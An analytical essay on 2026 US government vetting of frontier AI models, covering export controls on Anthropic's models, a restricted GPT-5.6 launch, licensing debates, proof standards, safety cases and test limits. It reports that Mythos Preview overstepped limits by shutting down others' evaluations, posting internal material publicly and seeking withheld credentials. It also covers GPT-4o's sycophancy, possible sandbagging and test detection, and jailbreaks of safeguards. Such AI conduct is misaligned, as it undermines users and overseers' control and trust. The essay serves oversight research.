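At the start of summer 2026, the United States had voluntary testing through CAISI but did not make testing a condition of release. This approach had begun to look inadequate in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

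*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump nearly signed an executive order on AI in late May. The White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony. Then Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the text overnight, and Trump withdrew it, saying he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order. The main change was to cut the maximum period of early government access to new models from 90 days to 30.

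The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait more than 30 days. Only skill at cyberattacks makes a model "covered", so the term excludes models that are dangerous only in biology.

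Every step is optional for the developer. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once enough companies join, and that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model exceeds a classified threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reports, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, mocked the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

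### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular firm that it needs an export licence. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and required an individual licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model.

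That included foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with them as an export. DW reported that it also included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the prompts had given access only to routine defensive work, which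 Fable's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, but it says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the company's comparison is right, the shutdown withheld little from attackers, who could have used another model. If it's wrong, the government might have found the flaw during its 30 days of access under the order, before anyone else had the model.

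Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but its letter didn't mention Fable (Fortune, 2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, writing that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned on 1 July.

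According to DW, the letter linked the lifting of the restrictions to Anthropic's agreement to proactively look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with officials. The company's announcement included four commitments, some of which built on earlier work. The first was to give government evaluators expanded access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release. Anthropic also asked for binding regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

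### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict its launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies.

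Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also describes the participants as government-approved. The memo is the more believable of OpenAI's two versions because it was written for colleagues who needed to know how the launch would work.

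GPT-5.6 had not failed OpenAI's own test, because it stayed below the Critical level in the company's Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version found bugs and some components of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of A100 chip time on an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. The White House asked for the limit while it was still working out how to test new models, so OpenAI may have been waiting partly for the government to settle on a procedure.

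OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It called the preview a short-term step and argued that such a process shouldn't become the default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. On 8 July the administration gave "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The restriction had lasted 13 days.

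### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. It concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, but argues that the steps do in combination, because the government set the standard, influenced who could have a model early, and decided when the public could have it. OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose its newest product overnight, so it could hardly treat a White House request as optional. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar point to a Chinese newspaper, calling the arrangement a "soft compliance system" in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

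The administration's order describes the scheme as voluntary and disclaims licensing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

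The disclaimer is also narrower than it seems. It provides only that one section of the order doesn't authorise a licensing requirement. It doesn't forbid officials from imposing one under another law, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers. The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the order and the export controls. The two did conflict politically, but the Commerce Department didn't need the order's authority for its action against Anthropic.

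Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic was under a licensing requirement, since it needed a government licence to serve foreign nationals. The requirement came three days after release, however, so it worked like an emergency order rather than a condition of release. OpenAI's case is closer to a release condition because the government intervened before release, but calling it one depends on a guess about what would have happened if the company had refused. After the Fable shutdown, OpenAI could reasonably guess that refusing would have serious consequences.

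In June 2026, neither company could look up what it had to prove, which agency would decide or how long the decision could take. A licensing law would normally set these terms publicly. Instead, the companies had to negotiate them for each model, and the government could refuse a release without having to publish a standard or defend its decision. Critics fear that a president might abuse such power, which is part of the wider case against a binding condition.

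### The unpublished framework and releases since

The order gave agencies 60 days to replace this improvisation with a procedure, and they roughly met the deadline. An official said on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff from more than ten companies went to the White House the next day to review it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. 高 adds that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, and that no single department or official was in charge.

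The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Open models were still less capable than the best American closed ones, which is an argument for starting with the closed ones. But review before release matters most for the open models that the exemption leaves out, because no order like the one in June could switch off downloaded copies. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 suggests that the gap in ability had already closed for some of the simpler hacking tasks.

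Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked what standards the administration was using and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic. In a coalition letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Trump to release the framework. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret.

Companies kept releasing frontier models in the meantime, including Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Without the framework's text, an outsider can't readily tell what the government asked of these models or whether it asked for changes. The companies' own caution makes this even harder to tell. OpenAI released Astra late and in stages, as it had GPT-5.6, but the company's own Preparedness Framework is enough to explain that without any government request.

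At the end of September, the administration added another voluntary measure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. The four-point plan centers on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a sign that the United States will stay with self-regulation.

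The commitment left the earlier framework secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating developer can also share a model with foreign governments. The last question is important to the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before release.

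## What a developer would have to prove

A law that made release depend on testing would have to specify what the tests must show. Legislators, companies and researchers have proposed at least five standards, and the same model can pass some and fail others.

### Five standards applied to one model

A hypothetical model saves 5,000 lives a year by helping doctors with diagnoses and companies with new drugs. It can also help someone with basic laboratory training make a known biological weapon, though it can't replace an expert. If anyone could use it without safeguards, the annual chance of an attack that killed a million people would rise by 1 in 1,000. On a hosted service with good safeguards, it would rise by only 1 in 10,000. Nobody could know these numbers so precisely, but even if everyone did, the standards would lead to different decisions about the model's release.

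| Standard | Hosted with safeguards | Weights published | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability above a threshold | Fails at Anthropic's CB-1 level | Fails | A higher threshold |
| Safeguards adequate to the capability | Passes if a 90% reduction in risk is enough | Fails | A stricter meaning of "adequate" |
| No more risk than models already available | Fails if it is the first of its kind | Fails if it is the first of its kind | An equally able model that anyone can download |
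| Benefits greater than risks | Passes | Passes | A risk ten times higher than estimated, for the published weights |
| Total risk below 1 in 100,000 a year | Fails | Fails | A higher limit |

A ceiling on dangerous capability is the simplest rule, because the developer only has to measure the model. The imagined model is roughly at CB-1, so it would pass under a ceiling at CB-2, where a model can stand in for scarce experts. Neither the safeguards nor the 5,000 lives would affect whether it passes. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies treat a capability threshold as a tripwire that stops a release, while others use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. They also found that companies often leave out a safety margin to account for abilities the tests miss and improvements after testing.

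Under a safeguards standard, a developer can sell a dangerous model if the protections around it are good enough. The two standards lead to different results for Astra. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, but a ceiling at the Critical level would have kept it off the market. The difficulty is deciding which safeguards are "adequate". Two honest experts could disagree about whether a 90% reduction in risk is enough, and OpenAI's own phrase, "sufficiently minimized", wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

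The marginal-risk standard compares a model with what people can already get. If a rival has published an equally able model, the imagined model adds almost no danger and passes, even if people can download it. If it is the first of its kind, it fails, because any increase in danger is too much. Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument when it pointed out that Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable. The argument is reasonable for one model, but applying it to one model after another can let the danger build up. If regulators let each new model be 5% more dangerous than the best one available, the tenth would be 63% more dangerous than the original.

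The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, partly avoids this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. But another clause covers help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a downloadable model offers is publicly available.

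The same bill has the clearest version of a benefit-risk standard. It defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. The hosted version of the imagined model passes, because it would save 5,000 lives a year and cause 100 expected deaths (a million deaths times 1 in 10,000). But the version without safeguards also passes, with 1,000 expected deaths, so the developer could leave out safeguards that would prevent 900 expected deaths a year and still meet the definition. Older safety rules often deal with this by requiring companies to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", which makes cheap precautions compulsory even when the benefits already exceed the risk.

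The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count, or whether a million deaths in one attack are worse than the same number spread over many years. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would make its own assessment and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. Fathom supports the bill and likes that it combines one public standard with competing verifiers who can improve their methods. That flexibility is useful, but two verifiers could apply the same definition to the imagined model and disagree because one expected ten times as many attacks.

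A numerical limit on total risk would settle some of these arguments in advance. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Both versions of the imagined model would fail a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. At a limit of 1 in 5,000, the hosted version would pass if the model posed no other serious risk, but the downloadable version would still fail. The total has to include risks from cyberattacks and loss of control as well as biology, whereas companies' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately. Even a well-chosen limit for one model could allow too much risk worldwide, because twenty models that each just met it could together carry about twenty times the risk.

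No single standard works well for every release. A ceiling on a model's capabilities suits published weights, since people who download them may be able to remove the safeguards. For a hosted service, a ceiling would rule out many useful medical applications that good safeguards might make safe to offer. Under the negligence standard in ordinary injury law, a court would instead judge the care the developer took.

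### Who has to prove it

The imagined model had exact numbers, but the estimates for a real one would be more like a range. Suppose experts put the added risk of an attack somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the legal limit is 1 in 100,000. Whether the model can be sold then depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that the risk is below the limit, it can't, and the model stays off the market. If the government has to prove that the risk is above the limit, it can't do that either, and the model goes on sale.

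New models will often be in this position, because few people outside the company have used them. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposes that the law prohibit a release unless the developer proves safety, security and net public benefit. The FRONTIER Act instead puts the burden of proof on the government for its emergency orders. A developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the commerce secretary then has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

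The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a model's safety. A developer who must prove safety has a reason to pay for better tests. If the government must prove danger, a developer may be better off not looking closely for it, unless another rule forces it to test or to open its records. But waiting for evidence can also do harm. If the imagined model is in fact safe, about 400 people die for every month that a regulator holds it back.

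The standard of proof also matters. If the experts' best guess of the risk is 1 in 200,000, the developer can probably show that the risk is more likely than not to be below the limit, but it can't show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit. A law that puts the burden of proof on developers but accepts "more likely than not" may therefore be less strict than it sounds.

A developer who fails to prove that a model is safe needn't be permanently barred from releasing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes "release gate regulation", in which a regulator could authorise high-risk models based on independent tests. If the tests didn't show acceptable safety, the regulator could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training. That seems better than a simple yes or no, but the regulator also needs a deadline so that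 it can't keep asking for tests indefinitely.

### Safety cases

A developer could set out its proof in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from car-making to healthcare have adopted it since. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future AI rules.

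A safety case for the imagined model would begin with a claim, such as "offering this model as a hosted service raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by less than 1 in 10,000". The developer would have to base the claim on one of the standards above, because the safety-case method doesn't supply a standard. The developer would then divide the claim into smaller ones: the classifier stops nearly all dangerous requests, staff notice people who keep trying and close their accounts, and thieves can't steal the weights. The evidence might be red-team results, trials with novices in a laboratory, and a security audit.

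Developers can easily neglect the argument, which explains why that evidence supports the claims. A red team's failure to break the classifier matters only if the team was about as skilled and patient as a real attacker, so the developer has to give reasons for thinking it was. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template that gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two.

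Google DeepMind published a real example in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim was that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument was that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

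Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) disputes both steps. It challenges the first by citing accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. If one faulty update can do this much damage under ordinary supervision, a model with access to the same systems might not need to be highly skilled at deception to do the same.

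On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The developer hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The reviewers had to choose their own definition of severe harm because the safety case didn't contain one.

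These objections suggest that someone outside the company has to challenge its safety case, though they don't show that Gemini was dangerous. Google DeepMind deserves credit for publishing an argument clear enough to challenge. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to find problems that its builders have stopped noticing. But their review took four person-months, and some outside evaluators get only a few days before a release. Another problem is that a safety case may not remain valid for long. This one relied on the model lacking situational awareness, among other abilities, and developers are working to increase situational awareness because it makes a product more useful.

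Feakins and colleagues object more fundamentally that AI developers tend to write safety cases only about the moment of release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. An argument that begins after training can easily become "paper safety", a document that justifies what the company had already decided to do. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases suit mature technologies but may create false confidence when risks are numerous and hard to model.

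A regulator could also receive a persuasive safety case that nobody in charge understands, particularly if an AI wrote much of it. Two of the Gemini reviewers contributed to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that the person who approves a release should have to show that they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The paper includes tests of these abilities, but they hadn't yet been tried on anyone.

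OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. This requirement would move the safety argument to an earlier stage, as Feakins and colleagues want. But if developers can't yet meet the aviation standard, a law that demanded it now would come close to a ban.

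### What clean trials can show

Some of the evidence will be test runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that it gets through n independent test conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the developer finds the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

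Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time. To show fewer than one failure in ten million conversations, the developer needs about 30 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47 million trials.

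A model that only just met the standard would almost certainly fail this test, because a true rate of one failure in ten million conversations produces three failures on average in thirty million. To have a 90% chance of finishing the test without a failure, the model would have to fail only about once in 285 million conversations, which is about 28 times better than the law required. The rule would therefore block many models that met the legal standard.

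Someone also has to grade the answers. At a minute each, grading thirty million conversations would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. An automatic grader is much faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A developer may learn little more from thirty million rewordings of 1,000 questions than from the 1,000 questions alone, in which case the bound would still be near 0.3%.

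It also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and this assumption is the more serious problem. Suppose the test left out 1% of the kinds of conversation found in real use, weighted by how often they occur, perhaps because they are in a rare language or involve a new tool. If the model failed in all of these conversations, its overall failure rate would be about 1%, which is 100,000 times the rate the developer thought it had ruled out. More trials of the old kind wouldn't detect these failures. Updating the model or its safeguards can create the same problem, because the trials without failures tested the earlier version.

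Attackers don't behave like a random sample of users. Suppose 3,000 independent attempts to get past a classifier all fail. The upper bound on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is then about 0.1% per attempt. If the true rate is 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and a method that works once may work again for everyone who hears of it.

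Direct testing cannot show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. To show by experience alone that the yearly chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000, the world would need 30,000 years without one. Developers instead have to estimate the chance from how many people would try, how much the model would help them, and how often they would succeed. Ziosi and colleagues describe such a method, which starts with the risk without AI and uses test scores to estimate how much a model changes each step. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk. Where there are no data, the estimates depend on expert judgment, and a mistake in one step carries through to the total. Barrett and colleagues found that it takes vastly more evidence to show aviation-level reliability than everyday reliability. A developer therefore has a stronger case if it can show that a model lacks an ability needed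 to cause a disaster than if it reports a very small probability of one.

Common harms to users are much easier to measure. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations with people in distress, a test of 10,000 realistic conversations will probably find about ten of them. Three thousand trials with no dangerous replies would show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and the developer can check the result against real conversations after a limited release. The developer still has to decide what counts as one trial. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some harm builds up over months and many separate chats, so a realistic trial may have to simulate months of use. Running 3,000 of those is far more work than asking 3,000 single questions.

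## How much present tests can show

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far of test results stopping a general release. Anthropic finished the model in April 2026 and decided not to sell it to the public because, during testing, it had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and had often turned them into working attacks, with very little human help. Anthropic gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work.

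Standard tests of hacking skill had become almost useless by the time Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. The model solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran from a public set called Cybench, on all ten attempts at each. Anthropic learned more from a test on an old version of the Firefox browser. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes and, in 250 trials, asked it to turn one into an attack that could run its own code. Mythos Preview could do this reliably, whereas the company's previous model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so success in it was not enough to attack a real user.

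No rule required Anthropic to make this decision. The company wrote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risk. Staff looked at the results and used their own judgment.

OpenAI had similar evidence about its own model, GPT-5.5, but released it sixteen days later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the release followed its full set of safety tests and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers, which it thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

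Ten attempts are far too few to tell a 20% success rate from a 30% one. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI also cautioned that its simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. If a law had set the limit at 70% on the expert tasks, it would have blocked GPT-5.5 and allowed Mythos Preview.

The two companies probably disagreed more about their safeguards than about their models' abilities. Anthropic wanted to develop better safeguards before offering a model of this kind to everyone, while OpenAI thought its safeguards were ready. AISI's testers then developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but that AISI couldn't verify how well the final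 version worked.

### Flaws that companies fixed first

Most flaws that outside testers find don't stop a release, because the company repairs them and goes ahead. AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes AISI's unusually deep access to versions of the models without some of their guardrails, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse.

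AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, enforcement and classifiers. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary attackers before they succeeded. OpenAI also had 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety make 110 attempts to attack the agent. Sixteen of the attempts exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch, according to VentureBeat.

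CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it found two serious flaws only when it tested the released product. An attacker who also tricked the AI could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic has made similar repairs. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it changed the design of its classifiers after AISI and CAISI found ways past several versions. Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5 showed that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its claude.ai app. But businesses that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their users may not benefit.

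Repairing a known flaw makes a model safer but reveals little about how many flaws remain. According to Penligent's account of the GPT-5.6 system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones.

A failed safety test is better evidence than a passed one. A model that writes a working attack has shown that it can, but a model that doesn't may lack the ability or may not have been tested hard enough. Present tests are therefore a safer legal basis for blocking a release than for allowing one, at least where the tests measure what a model is able to do.

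### What testers missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

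The update had looked good in OpenAI's checks, which the company describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. It then gave the update to a small number of users, compared their reactions with reactions to the old version, and found that they seemed to like the update.

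Nobody had measured sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this had become part of the release process. Experts who spent time talking to the model came closest to noticing the problem. Some told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the good test results despite their unease.

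Part of the trouble was that the trial with real users had the same bias as the training. OpenAI had started rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The company then judged the model in the trial partly by thumbs-up marks. A model that had learned to please people at the cost of their interests would do well in both the training and the trial.

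OpenAI watched how people used the update over the weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The withdrawal took only about a day, but hundreds of millions of people could have used the model in the meantime.

A legal condition might not have helped. The FRONTIER Act's reports, for instance, cover catastrophic risks, which don't include flattery. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. A company can act on such evidence, but an agency that has to defend its decision in court would find it much harder to block a product on that basis.

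Anthropic had a comparable surprise in 2026 with an early version of Mythos Preview, though during internal use rather than after a public release. The company had delayed wide internal use for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of assessment, including replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

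Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down all users' similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. It also posted internal technical material on a public site against the user's wishes and looked for login credentials the company had deliberately withheld. The 24-hour check had caught none of the most worrying behaviour.

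Anthropic gave several reasons. Its automated tests couldn't convincingly imitate very long working sessions, where the trouble tended to occur, and the one-day limit led people to look for blatant failures. The behaviour was also rare, with the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its outputs. By the 3/n bound, it takes about 30,000 clean trials to show a rate that low. Monitored use by staff detected the behaviour better than the tests did. After changing the training, the company saw nothing as severe from the final version.

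Evaluators can also overlook harm that occurs during their own tests. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations and found three occasions since April on which Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems. Fable 5 went on sale in 2026 with the gap in its safeguards that Amazon's researchers exploited, although Anthropic disputes that the gap gave attackers anything new.

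### Why results and real use differ

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the report. It finds that present methods don't reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment, and that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. It also reports that testing led several companies to add safeguards to models they released in 2025, because the tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

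One cause is that testers may not bring out a model's full abilities. A model can fail at a task with one set of tools and succeed with another, or with more time. OpenAI's framework, in a passage quoted by Stelling and colleagues, treats any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". When outside testers gave Mythos Preview cyber tasks, its performance was still improving when it reached their limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score. A law with a ceiling on capability would have to specify how hard testers must try before a low score counts as a pass.

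The short testing periods that Charnock and colleagues criticise have a similar effect. A few more days can change what testers find. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, its experts first thought that two flaws were useless to an attacker, and only after further analysis did they work out how to combine them into a working attack. With an earlier deadline, they might have reported nothing serious.

Limited access can hide problems even from testers with plenty of time. They may run into a commercial product's guardrails, and limits on the number of requests may prevent them from collecting enough answers for a statistically meaningful result. Deep access, however, produces results that need more interpretation. AISI found some weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards while account bans were switched off. A real attacker would have had a harder time, so a count of AISI's successes would overstate the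 danger to the public.

Test results can also become outdated when a company changes the system afterward. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards because of AISI's findings, so AISI's results no longer described the product. A regulator could require another test after every repair, but if testers found a universal jailbreak in every round, testing might never end.

The same model can also get different results depending on the software around it and the format of the questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. Multiple-choice tests can give misleading results for a model that people will use for open-ended work, as can tests of the bare model when it will work as an agent with tools. A difference that large could decide a legal case. Under a pass mark of 90%, like the one in China's standard, a model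 that scored 95% in one format might fail with 80% in another, and its developer would prefer the first.

Even a well-run test may not resemble real use closely enough. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. In a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

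*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that fixed tests of a model's answers before release cannot, even in principle, detect harms that take months to develop, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of skills that people stop practising. That is true of tests that grade single answers. It's less clear for long simulated relationships or a limited release with follow-up, which could at least give an early warning. The paper's figures on monitoring after release are discouraging, though. Fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9% of small firms do.

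### When a release condition is worth its cost

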